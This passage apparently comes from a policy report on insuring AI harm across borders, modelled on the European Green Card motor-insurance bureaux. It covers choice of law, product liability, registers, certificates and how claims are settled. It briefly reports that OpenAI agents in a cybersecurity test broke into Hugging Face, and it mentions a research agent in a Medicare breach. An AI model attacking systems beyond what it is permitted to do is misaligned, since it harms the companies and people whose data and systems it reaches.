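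Three months later, in *Petillo* (2014), the Court accepted an Italian law that awarded less for minor injuries from road accidents than for the same injuries from other causes. The law reduced what the driver owed, and the insurer still covered all of it. A country may therefore set low compensation for an injury, but it can't let the insurer pay less than the victim is awarded.

The same distinction explains two rulings on victims who were at fault. In *Candolin* (2005), Finnish law denied compensation to passengers who should have noticed that their driver was drunk. The Court ruled that a country could not refuse or disproportionately reduce insurance compensation because a passenger had contributed to the injury. But in *Ambrósio Lavrador* (2011), where the parents of a child cyclist killed in a collision with a car sought compensation, Portuguese law excluded the driver's liability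 if the victim alone had caused the accident. The Court ruled that the directives did not prevent this.

National law can also exclude a whole kind of loss. In a case against the German insurer HUK-Coburg (2022), relatives of a woman who died in an accident in Germany claimed for their grief. German law at the time required proof that the grief had made them ill, and the Court allowed that condition. The family had an insurer to claim from under EU law, but could claim only for damage that German law recognised.

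### One pedestrian under two laws

Suppose a pedestrian looking at her phone steps out from between two parked vans and a car with Polish plates hits her. The driver was within the speed limit and could not have stopped in time. Her medical costs, lost earnings and pain come to €400,000. Courts in different countries would value these losses differently, but using the same figure for all of them makes the comparison easier.

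In Dublin, Irish law applies, and the driver owes damages only for negligence. He did nothing careless, so he, his insurer and both bureaus owe her nothing.

In Lyon, assuming she lives in France, French law applies. The Badinter law of 5 July 1985 gives her the full €400,000. Under this law, a driver can't escape liability to an injured pedestrian by blaming another person's act or an event beyond anyone's control. Her own carelessness counts against her only if it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. French courts reserve "inexcusable" for deliberate and exceptionally dangerous conduct, and stepping out while reading a message falls well short of that. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people can claim even after inexcusable conduct, unless they sought the injury.

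If the driver had been speeding, an Irish court might have divided the blame equally.

| The driver's conduct | Payable in Dublin | Payable in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Careful; the pedestrian alone was careless | €0 | €400,000 |
| Speeding; the pedestrian was equally to blame | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Speeding; the pedestrian did nothing wrong | €400,000 | €400,000 |

The Polish policy and its premium are identical in every row. The insurance ensures that the pedestrian receives what the local law gives her, but it does not improve that law. The level of cover matters only for larger losses. If she needed €8 million of care and the car's home country required €6.45 million of cover, the insurer would still owe the full €8 million in Lyon, because the French requirement is higher.

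Ireland and France have shared a bureau system for decades despite this gap. The gap causes little trouble because drivers are at fault in many accidents, so most seriously injured pedestrians can claim something under either law. An AI scheme would have less of this overlap to rely on.

### AI harm without a single place

An insurer could already use the wording of Article 14 in an AI policy, which would then cover a declared deployment in every participating country, under the applicable law and up to the higher of the two required sums. But a car is in only one country at a time, usually the one where it is based, while a chatbot can serve fifty countries at once. Its insurer would need to know where the users are before it could estimate the cost of the cover.

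Rome II works fairly well for physical injuries. In Tran's medical chatbot example, an EU court following Article 4 would apply the law of the country where the patient was injured, wherever the carer typed the question.

If the court treated the chatbot as a product, Article 5 would apply instead. The court would first apply the law of the patient's country of residence, if the firm marketed the product there. Otherwise it would turn to the country where someone acquired the product, and then to the country of the injury, with the same condition. If the firm could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the chosen country, it could rely on its own country's law. These rules suit physical goods, but it is less clear whether a firm "markets" a chatbot in every country where people can open its website.

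Rome II excludes defamation and violations of privacy, so even within the EU, each country's courts use their own rules to choose which law applies. That would affect the patients of a small clinic whose records an AI agent had leaked, and anyone whom a chatbot had falsely accused of bribery. These are among the most obvious ways for AI to harm people at a distance.

Financial loss falls within the regulation, but it can be hard to say where it occurred. Suppose an Irish firm's agent corrupts a Dutch wholesaler's stock records, held on a server in Finland, and shops in Spain lose their deliveries. The Spanish losses are probably indirect consequences, like the grief of the father in Romania, so they would not make Spanish law apply. But lawyers could argue at length about whether the direct damage happened on the server in Finland or in the Dutch company's accounts.

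A faulty update could also injure patients in twenty countries at once, and Article 4 would apply each country's law to the injuries there. An insurer might then have to apply twenty laws to one mistake, fully compensating some patients and paying others with identical injuries nothing. The Polish insurer's payouts differ just as unfairly between Dublin and Lyon, but rarely between victims of the same event.

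Unlike a pedestrian hit by a driver, an AI victim may also have a contract with the firm that harmed them. A court can treat an existing contract as a reason to apply another country's law. Businesses can agree in advance which law will govern future damage if they negotiate the agreement freely, but a consumer can do so only after the damage has occurred. The patient in Tran's example never agreed to anything and keeps the ordinary protection. A clinic that accepted a software company's terms might have to argue about whether it had freely negotiated them.

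Countries that set up an AI bureau could avoid much of this by agreeing on one rule, such as applying the law of the victim's country of residence to every claim, as long as the deployer offered its system there. Victims would then claim under a law that their local bureau knew well, and deployers could limit their exposure by choosing where they opened accounts. However, the rule would require legislation or a treaty, because insurers can't change a victim's rights by agreement among themselves. Motor insurers could bind one another by contract partly because courts already applied the law of the place where the accident happened.

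### Harm for which nobody is liable

Choosing a law does not help if that law makes no one liable, as in the example of the pedestrian in Dublin. The gap in liability is wider for AI, and in Europe it depends mostly on the kind of harm.

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, closes part of this gap. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took all reasonable care. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could bring in the American company whose model the chatbot uses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to claim from an importer or authorised representative in the EU.

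Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The directive also stops countries from capping a producer's total liability for identical defective items, which they could previously do at €70 million or more.

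The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so some open-weight models would not be covered. An AI system on the market before 9 December stays under the 1985 rules unless its maker substantially modifies it.

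| Harm to an individual | How an EU court finds the applicable law | Claim without fault under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| A defective chatbot recommends a dangerous dose | Rome II, normally the country of residence or injury | Yes |
| An agent leaks a clinic's patient records | Each country's own rules | Only for medically recognised psychological harm |
| A chatbot falsely accuses someone of bribery | Each country's own rules | Only for medically recognised psychological harm |
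| An agent loses a person's savings | Rome II, where the direct loss occurs | No |

A victim without a product claim may still have another one, for instance under data protection or defamation law. Otherwise she usually has to prove that the deployer was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made that easier. According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI liability directive*, courts would have presumed a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Victims would generally still have had to prove fault. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October.

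The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable, so it also fits awkwardly with a duty to insure that falls on deployers. If the chatbot's design was defective and the clinic using it did nothing wrong, a policy covering only the clinic's liability would pay nothing. An AI policy would therefore have to cover harm from the deployment whether the clinic or the developer was liable. That is broader than a motor policy, which does not cover the carmaker's liability.

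### The argument over new liability rules

In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and wanted a law that also covered model testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, and needed less regulation.

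The Commission has taken a similar position to Kokalari's. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of the Commission's technology policy, repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. Supporters of withdrawing the AI liability directive wanted simpler rules and more investment. An opponent in Parliament had earlier called the directive "profoundly unnecessary", arguing that nobody had found a case that existing law didn't cover (Agence Europe, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*).

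The division does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's centre-right group, joined the Italian socialist Brando Benifei in asking the Commission to update and revive the proposal, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reported. Voss had earlier complained that companies face 27 different liability laws.

The complaint that national liability laws differ is a weak argument for a shared law if the aim is to get victims paid, since motor insurers have coped with the same differences for decades. The better argument for new rules is that some victims have no realistic claim under any of the 27 national laws. The AI Act doesn't solve that problem, because its fines don't go to the person harmed, although a breach may help her prove fault. Kokalari's side is right that more liability would add to companies'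 costs, but victims already bear some of those costs.

Political leaders and AI executives have moved towards some form of company liability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. When an interviewer asked the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whether Altman should be personally liable for incidents involving agents, he answered that "it should be the companies" first (Insurance Journal, *AI Liability Should Fall First on AI Companies, Not CEOs*, 2026). Company liability would suit a bureau better than personal liability, because an insurer can cover a company's deployments without insuring each of its managers. Altman's framework would help the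 clinic's patients only if it covered their losses as well as the attack on the clinic.

### The American debate

In the United States, the disagreement is mainly over whether existing law is enough. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But legal experts cited in the article doubt that current law is strong enough, and few precedents show how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business using its system. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic also treats liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

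American courts already hold people liable for harm from ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, even when they take care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that the same doctrine should apply to advanced AI. The law professor Paul Ohm, a witness at a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2026, told the news site Tech Policy Press that existing laws might apply but that legislation would be better, because otherwise the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law". Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, put it more simply: "if you break it, you pay for it". Liu (2026) reports these remarks in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

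Strict liability faces three practical objections, according to Kahn (2026) in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. It might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last two are plausible. A developer that gives its model away has no revenue to pay for strangers' mistakes, and one that is liable for a hospital's use of its model may prefer to sell medical advice itself. Making the deployer strictly liable instead would weaken both objections, but it would do less to make developers careful.

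In November, the White House's AI task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report incidents. The task force had threatened companies with consequences in October, and *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes the change as a turnaround. It may be less of a setback for victims than it sounds, because the advice concerns action by regulators and not private claims for damages. More reporting could also help victims, who can't claim for incidents they never hear about. A bureau could accept lighter penalties for companies that report quickly, so long as they or their insurers still paid for the harm.

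The American debate over liability matters most to American victims. Under Rome II, a patient injured in Spain would normally claim under Spanish law, even if an American company had built the model. A new American rule, whether strict liability or something more lenient, would not ordinarily change that claim, although a Spanish judgment might be hard to enforce in the United States.

An international scheme can therefore start before Europe and America agree on liability, as the Green Card did before anyone had reconciled Irish and French law. But its members would need to give victims at least a workable claim for any harm the policies cover. The EU's obvious starting point is physical injury, because from 9 December every member state should have a no-fault claim for people injured by newly marketed AI products. Cover for leaked records or lost savings would have to rely on national laws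 that vary much more, or wait until governments agree on who should be liable.

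## Checking that a foreign vehicle or AI system is insured

A policy helps a victim only if somebody can find out that it exists. The cyclist in Berlin has a photograph of a Polish number plate but no policy number. The bureaux' Internal Regulations contain two methods for cases like hers. Under the card method, a certificate proves that the foreign vehicle is insured. Under the plate method, the bureaux treat every vehicle normally based in a member country as insured, so nobody needs to check for a policy.

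### The card method

Section II of the Internal Regulations applies between bureaux that rely on the Green Card. A driver gets the card from an insurer at home and shows it at the border. According to MIB's *Insurance and accident advice for driving abroad*, British drivers need one in Albania, Azerbaijan, Moldova, North Macedonia, Tunisia, Turkey and Ukraine.

For decades the card was a sheet of green paper. Since 1 January 2025, every country in the system has also had to accept a PDF on a phone or similar device, according to the annual report of the Swiss bureau and guarantee fund, *Das Nationale Versicherungsbüro Schweiz und der Nationale Garantiefonds Schweiz* (Wernli, 2026).

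After an accident, the handling bureau asks the bureau named on the card to confirm that the card is valid. The Council of Bureaux's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Internal Regulations* (2003), last updated in 2022, lists the details needed for this check: the bureau or country code, the insurer, the card's serial number and the vehicle's registration number. If the bureau named on the card doesn't answer within six weeks, the card counts as valid and that bureau must guarantee the claim.

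The default is the opposite when the handling bureau can't identify a card. It may ask the bureau of the country where the vehicle was supposedly registered whether the vehicle was validly insured that day. But if the bureau it asks says no, or doesn't reply within six weeks, that bureau owes nothing. The bureaux adopted this rule in 2019 because police in many countries record fewer accidents, which leaves more victims without card details. The difference between the defaults makes sense because a card, unlike a guess about where a lorry came from, is evidence that a particular bureau made a promise.

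A false card can bind a bureau too. If somebody forges a Turkish card for a lorry registered in Turkey, the Turkish bureau must honour it. If the lorry is registered in Ukraine, the Turkish bureau can refuse if it proves that the lorry isn't registered in Turkey. The same rule covers stolen blank cards that have been filled in. A bureau may also reject a few obvious fakes, such as a card with the wrong layout or without any dates. But if an insurer issues a genuine card by mistake, its bureau must honour the card even when the vehicle is registered in another country.

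Drivers without a valid card can buy insurance at the border. A British driver must do this to enter Egypt or Algeria, which are outside the system, and may have to do it in Turkey if they forget their card. Border insurance usually covers only the country the driver is entering, but a policy sold for a vehicle entering the European Economic Area from outside must cover the whole area. The arrangement depends on having an official at the border who can turn uninsured cars away.

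### The plate method

Under Section III of the Internal Regulations, each bureau guarantees payment for accidents involving vehicles normally based in its country, "whether the vehicle is insured or not". The bureaux call this deemed insurance cover, and it allowed European countries to stop checking insurance at their shared borders.

Somebody still has to identify the plate correctly. The handling bureau can ask another bureau to confirm that a vehicle is normally based in its country, and six weeks without a reply again counts as confirmation. But if a witness remembers the letters "PL" and writes down the wrong number, the guarantee doesn't apply, because nobody can establish for certain where the car came from. The cyclist's photograph is valuable because it can prevent this mistake.

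Plates can be false or out of date, and the Council of Bureaux has rules for these cases as well as for bad cards.

| What went wrong | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| A bureau did not answer a query about an identified card within six weeks | The bureau named on the card |
| The card was false, but the vehicle was registered in the named bureau's country | The bureau named on the card |
| The authorities issued a genuine plate on the basis of false papers | The bureau of the country that issued the plate |
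| The plate stopped belonging to the vehicle less than three months before the accident, and nobody had registered the vehicle elsewhere | The bureau of the country that issued the plate |
| The vehicle had a fake plate, or none when it needed one | The guarantee fund of the country of the accident |

These rules generally place the cost of a failed check on the body best able to prevent the failure, not on the victim, although the Internal Regulations don't state this as a general principle. The Turkish bureau can press its insurers to guard their blank cards. Poland can check the papers of people who apply for plates, but it can't stop a thief in Berlin from putting a fake Polish plate on a stolen car. German police at least have a chance of catching the thief.

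A bureau pays for its licensing authority's mistakes without controlling that authority, although this gives it a reason to complain to its government. Victims are less secure under the card method because, when no bureau confirms cover, the handling bureau may proceed outside the Internal Regulations, and the victim has to rely on whatever national law provides.

Police can still look for uninsured drivers under a system of deemed cover. The EU's 2021 motor insurance directive lets member states use number plate recognition cameras to check foreign vehicles without stopping them. The checks can't be systematic or discriminatory, and they must be part of a general system that also checks local vehicles. They mainly help the insurers and motorists who pay for the guarantee, since the victim can claim whether or not a camera detects the car.

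### A plate for AI: the EU's register

Someone in Lyon can open a foreign chatbot's website and start using it at once, without any border check. The closest equivalent to a border is a company between the foreign system and its users, such as an app store, and the closest equivalent to a number plate is an entry in a public register that links a system to a responsible firm. The EU is building such a register under the AI Act.

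The EU AI Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers must register systems intended for certain high-risk uses in an EU database. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*).

In November 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing the registration rules for AI systems that serve a listed use but, in their provider's view, pose no significant risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept these systems in the database but reduced the information that providers must supply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

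The omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
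| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Before the omnibus, everything was due to apply by August 2027. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. An AI bureau that opened next year might therefore find little in the database until the end of 2027.

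Even a full database wouldn't show whether an AI system is insured, because the Act doesn't require anyone to enter an insurer or a policy number. The database will also mainly list providers, whereas the policy would belong to the deployer. If a Portuguese bank uses an American credit-scoring system, the database should name the American company, but the bank doesn't have to register unless it is a public authority.

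The database also covers only the Act's list of uses, not AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product. A chatbot that recommends doses might well count as a medical device, in which case the product rules would apply instead. An internal research agent like the one in the Medicare breach would probably not appear in the database.

Adding the deployer, the insurer and the dates of cover to the register would turn it into something like a vehicle register for the uses listed as high-risk. Extending it to every use that can injure people would be harder, because lawmakers would have to lengthen that list just after postponing the rules for the uses already on it.

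### The foreign provider's representative

The AI Act also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before offering a high-risk system there. This duty will take effect with the other high-risk rules. Foreign providers of general-purpose models already need a representative, though many open-source models are exempt.

The AI representative resembles the approved correspondent that a foreign motor insurer can have in the country of the accident. But the correspondent settles victims' claims, while the AI representative keeps technical documents and answers the authorities, and the Act doesn't require it to pay anyone. The new product liability rules may let a victim claim from a representative in some cases, but a small firm that holds documents for dozens of foreign companies could easily be unable to pay damages.

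The representative must also end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. That makes sense for enforcement, but it could leave a victim without a local contact when one is needed. In the motor system, the local bureau can take over a claim from a correspondent at any time, and the bureau that requested the correspondent's approval must reimburse the local bureau. An AI representative would likewise need a bureau that could take over its claims.

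Deployers don't need a representative. The Southeast Asian firm in Tran's example might need one if it sold its chatbot in Europe as its own product, because it would then be a provider too. A foreign consultancy that used somebody else's system to advise European clients would not need one.

### App stores, cloud hosts and payment services

A country could instead ask the companies that connect AI systems to their users to check for insurance. This would be closer to the border method, since these companies can turn away an uninsured system.

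| Checkpoint | When it could ask for a policy | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Before listing an app | Services that people open directly in a browser |
| Cloud host | Before renting out computing power | Copied models on a firm's own machines, or on a host in a country without the rule |
| Payment service | Before accepting a business as a customer | Free services, and agents that a firm uses internally |

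App stores are the easiest place to start checking that AI systems are insured. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect traders' identity and contact details before letting them sell to consumers, so also collecting an insurance policy number would be a small change. Payment services could ask for the same number when they take on a new business.

Cloud hosts can check firms that sell nothing to the public, but they often can't tell what a customer is using their machines for. A host might know that a ten-person company has rented powerful machines but not whether it is running a game or a medical chatbot. Finding out would mean inspecting customers' work, which hospitals and law firms would have good reason to resist.

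Open-weight models weaken all three checkpoints, because a firm that has downloaded one can offer it to the public on its own website. A country could block that website, but would have to find it first. Checks at an app store or a payment service would also have missed the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was neither listing nor selling it.

If these companies made the checks, the motor principle would suggest that they should pay when a check fails. An app store that listed an uninsured medical chatbot would then owe the bureau whatever it had paid the chatbot's victims. Full liability would probably make stores reject small developers, whose policies they could not easily assess. A more reasonable rule would charge the store only if it had failed to look up the policy. The bureau that ran the lookup service would pay for its own wrong answers, as a motor bureau does when it wrongly confirms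 cover.

### Certificates that computers can check

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each deployment. An assessment would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures: risk, alignment with its intended goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. Each country would set minimum scores for each field, such as healthcare.

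A deployment would have to reach every minimum. Suppose that each minimum is 70 and a system scores 95, 90, 88, 92 and 60. Its average is 85, but it fails because of the 60. Good records therefore can't make up for a missing off switch. In dangerous uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to clear the minimum. (For this to work, higher scores for risk and third-party effects must mean less harm, although Saparning defines both as amounts of harm.)

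The signed certificate would identify the deployment, its permitted scope, any conditions, its expiry date and whether it had been revoked. It would also contain a digital fingerprint of the evidence, so that any later changes to the evidence could be detected. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could query the certificate automatically, and a public log would record revocations.

Saparning's certificate is much closer to a Green Card than the EU database is, because it applies to a deployment in a particular country. But it would show that a system has permission to operate, not that anyone has insured it. To prove insurance, it would also need to name the insurer, the sum covered and the dates of cover.

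The dates matter more than they do for cars, because victims may not learn of AI harm for weeks, as in the Medicare breach. By then a certificate might have expired or been replaced, so the log would have to show who was covered on the day of the harm.

Saparning proposes that insurers make cover conditional on an active certificate. This could make deployers careful, but it would be bad for victims if revocation ended cover immediately. A hospital's AI system might drift outside its approved scope months before anyone noticed, and injure patients in the meantime. The motor rules suggest a better arrangement, in which the insurer stays liable to victims for a fixed period after the certificate lapses, just as a bureau remains bound for three months after a plate stops belonging to a car.

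The rule on false cards would be more expensive to apply to AI. Digital signatures would make certificates hard to forge, but a firm could still display a genuine certificate that belonged to another deployment. Thousands of users could rely on that certificate within a week, whereas a forged Green Card covers only one vehicle. A bureau could guarantee false certificates for firms established in its country, but it would need the power to take a certificate down quickly and warn users.

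A certificate only works if someone asks to see it. A hospital buying software would ask, but a carer typing a question about a dose would not. Someone running a copied model anonymously wouldn't apply for a certificate at all. In the last two cases, victims would be better off with a guarantee that doesn't depend on a document.

### Could a country accept deemed cover for AI?

Under deemed cover, France would, for example, treat every AI system from Ireland as insured. A patient in Lyon injured by an Irish company's chatbot would claim from the French bureau, and the Irish bureau would guarantee the claim even if the company had never bought a policy.

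Under the Internal Regulations, a vehicle of a type that needs no plate or other sign is normally based where the person who has custody of it permanently lives. A similar rule could treat an AI system as based where its deployer is established, regardless of who made the model or where the servers are. The Southeast Asian firm's chatbot would then be based in the firm's own country, not in the United States.

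Another problem is that a company can replace its AI model overnight. Car dealers' plates offer a solution. Dealers can often move a trade plate from one car to another, and the bureaux accept it as evidence of where a car is based if the authorised user or its agent attached it. An AI deployer could similarly have one registration number for all its declared uses and keep it when the model changed.

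Making the guarantee affordable is harder. A country with no list of deployers and no duty to insure would be guaranteeing an unknown number of systems, with few insurers to fund the guarantee. It would therefore need to impose a duty to insure before it could adopt deemed cover.

Companies can also choose their home country more easily than most car owners can. If one member had lax rules, firms could set up a company there and serve the rest of the world under its bureau's guarantee, leaving that country's insurers to pay for businesses they knew little about. Tying each AI system to the country where people actually manage it would help, although there would be disputes about which country that was.

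Motor traffic also flows in both directions. Wernli reports that in 2024, foreign vehicles caused 12,961 claims in Switzerland, and the Swiss bureau's counterparts abroad recorded 12,307 accidents caused by vehicles from Switzerland and Liechtenstein. The Swiss bureau therefore guarantees claims abroad on a similar scale to those that foreign bureaus guarantee in Switzerland. AI claims would be less balanced, since most large AI companies are based in a few countries. Making the deployer's country responsible would reduce the imbalance, because the Spanish bureau would guarantee claims against a Spanish clinic that used an American model. But an American bureau would still guarantee far more claims abroad than foreign bureaus guaranteed in the United States, because of American companies that serve foreign users directly.

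The Internal Regulations let two bureaux agree to apply the plate method in one direction only. An American bureau could guarantee American deployers in France without asking for the same in return, and its members would gain easier access to the French market.

With the Council of Bureaux's approval, a bureau may also let one of its insurers issue Green Cards in a country that has no bureau, if the insurer is established there. The Council first checks the bureau's reinsurance and its payment record over the previous three years, and each approval lasts one year. The same arrangement could bring cover to countries with hardly any AI insurance market, if an insurer from elsewhere was willing to open an office there.

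A country could reasonably accept deemed cover now for a narrow group of systems, such as medical chatbots from a home state that registers their deployers and enforces a duty to insure. Other systems would need a certificate. European motorists had to carry insurance cards for about twenty years before other countries accepted their number plates as proof of cover, and by then the bureaux had long experience of one another's insurers.

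Deemed cover would not help anyone who couldn't identify the deployer or its country. The Swiss guarantee fund received 3,353 new cases in 2025, and only 6.5 percent involved uninsured vehicles. Nearly all the others were hit-and-run accidents in which nobody could identify the driver, even though plates are compulsory. AI agents carry no plates, so the share of untraceable cases could be higher.

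## Paying the victim and settling the bill between countries

Once a bureau knows that the system covers a foreign vehicle, it has to pay the victim and then recover the money from abroad.

Suppose the cyclist in Berlin had shattered her hip rather than broken her wrist, and her care, lost earnings and pain came to €200,000. The Polish driver was at fault and had a valid policy.

### From the accident to the settlement

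DBGK, the German bureau, starts investigating when it hears of the accident. Under the Council of Bureaux's Internal Regulations, it should also tell the Polish insurer as soon as possible, although there is no penalty for an occasional lapse. DBGK may contact the cyclist but, according to the Council's explanatory memorandum, may not invite her to claim.

The bureau rarely settles the claim itself. A foreign insurer can nominate a correspondent in Germany, such as a local insurer or a claims firm, to settle claims for it. DBGK has three months to approve or refuse the nomination, which counts as approved if DBGK doesn't respond. Each insurer may have only one correspondent per country, so that victims have a single contact. Blees counts more than 1,580 insurers in the system and more than 400 correspondents, which means many correspondents must work for several insurers.

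The correspondent settles the claim in DBGK's name and on the Polish insurer's behalf. The bureau therefore guarantees payment to the cyclist, but the insurer still owes the money. The insurer is not allowed to tell the correspondent how to settle.

If the Polish insurer has no correspondent, DBGK handles the claim or appoints an agent. DBGK must send the insurer its best estimate of the final cost so that the insurer can set aside enough money, and must revise the estimate if, for example, the cyclist needs a second operation. DBGK can also accept court papers, so the cyclist can sue in Germany without serving documents in Poland.

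DBGK then settles the claim under German law "with complete autonomy". The insurer can ask to hear the decision before it becomes final, but can't veto it. In this example, DBGK handles the claim itself, pays the cyclist €200,000 and spends €10,000 on outside experts and lawyers.

### Why the bureau that decides does not bear the cost

According to *The Green Card Agreement*, a short guide from MABISZ, the Hungarian insurers' association, only the handling bureau may settle the claim under local law, and it must act in the foreign insurer's best interest. These two principles are in tension because DBGK is spending somebody else's money and has little to lose from a generous settlement.

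There are still good reasons for this arrangement. If the Polish insurer could overrule DBGK on German law, the cyclist would have to wait for a decision from Poland, which the bureau exists to prevent. If DBGK bore the cost, German insurers would pay for damage caused by drivers whose premiums went to Polish companies. The burden would be greatest in countries with a lot of foreign traffic.

DBGK can commit the Polish insurer only to what German compulsory insurance requires. If a settlement would go beyond those requirements but the Polish policy would cover it, DBGK normally needs the insurer's consent for the excess. Without that consent, DBGK may have to pay the excess itself. According to the Council of Bureaux, this applies even when a German court has ordered the larger payment, unless German law requires the bureau to take the policy's higher cover into account.

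Conflicts of interest can cost a bureau much more. Suppose a second car had been involved in the crash and DBGK gave the file to that car's insurer, which would save money by blaming the Polish driver. Unless the Polish insurer had agreed to this in writing, DBGK could recover only €105,000, half of the €210,000 it was otherwise owed.

Bureaux also earn little from settling claims generously. They charge a handling fee to cover their internal expenses, which NBI-NGF puts at 15 percent of the compensation, with a minimum of €200 and a maximum of €3,500. DBGK reaches the maximum fee when compensation is about €23,300, so it earns no more from a €200,000 settlement than from a €25,000 one.

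Bureaux also have an informal reason not to overpay, since most of them both send and receive bills. If DBGK routinely overpaid the victims of Polish drivers, it could expect little sympathy when it questioned a Polish settlement. This restraint would be weaker for AI, because bureaux in a few countries would receive most of the bills.

However, the Polish bureau can't refuse to pay just because it thinks the settlement was too high. A guarantee call is the formal demand that a guaranteeing bureau pay in place of its insurer. The Council of Bureaux's accepted reasons for rejecting one include missing details, missed deadlines, earlier payment of the same bill and a lack of confirmed cover, but not the size of the settlement. A bureau that wants to dispute the settlement has to use mediation or arbitration. The insurer can't do this itself, because only bureaux have rights under the Internal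 Regulations.

### A settlement made without the driver

The driver may be the person least able to influence a settlement. The Court of Justice's *Lietuvos Respublikos transporto priemonių draudikų biuras v Gintaras Dockevičius, Jurgita Dockevičienė* (2017) concerned a collision in Germany in July 2006 between a German taxi and an uninsured Lithuanian car. The police fined both drivers but couldn't establish exactly what had happened.

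The taxi driver claimed from DBGK in October 2010, and DBGK refused. According to Bobek (2017), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 23 March 2017*, he sued for €10,831.77 and lost twice in the regional court. In January 2012 the appeal court suggested a settlement of €4,095, since it would otherwise need a fresh hearing with witnesses. DBGK agreed and paid a further €3,643.71 in legal costs. It then billed the Lithuanian bureau €8,352.96, which was €614.25 more than the settlement and legal costs combined. That difference is exactly 15 percent of the compensation, which matches the handling fee.

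The Lithuanian bureau paid and then sued the driver and the car's owner for the money. Neither had taken part in the German case or the settlement, and the driver denied liability. A district court told them to prove that the settlement was wrong. A regional court reversed this and required the bureau to prove liability and damage, because the Internal Regulations bind only the bureaux. Lithuania's Supreme Court asked for guidance from the Court of Justice, which ruled that it had no jurisdiction to interpret the regulations.

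The regional court's view seems fairer, because the driver could not be expected to disprove a settlement that two institutions had reached without him. But under that view, a guaranteeing bureau may have to repay a foreign bureau at once and later fail to recover the money because the foreign bureau never collected the necessary evidence. An AI scheme could reduce this risk by requiring the handling bureau to notify the deployer and hear its account before settling, since the bureau would need the deployer's records anyway.

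### What the Polish insurer owes

After its last payment to the cyclist, DBGK has a year to send the Polish insurer a demand for reimbursement. The insurer then has two months to pay. It can ask for proof that the cyclist got her money, but waiting for it doesn't extend the deadline.

The insurer owes no interest if it pays within two months, but after that it owes 12 percent a year from the date of the demand, so missing the deadline by a day costs it about €4,200. After two months, DBGK can also make a guarantee call to the Polish bureau, which must pay the original sum and the interest within one month.

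Suppose DBGK pays six months after the demand. The interest is €210,000 × 12% × 6/12 = €12,600, which brings the total to €222,600.

| Time since the demand | What has happened | Amount due, before any handling fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | DBGK has billed the insurer | €210,000 |
| Just over 2 months | The insurer has missed its deadline | About €214,200 |
| 6 months | DBGK makes a guarantee call | €222,600 |
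| Just over 7 months | The Polish bureau has missed its deadline | About €224,826 |
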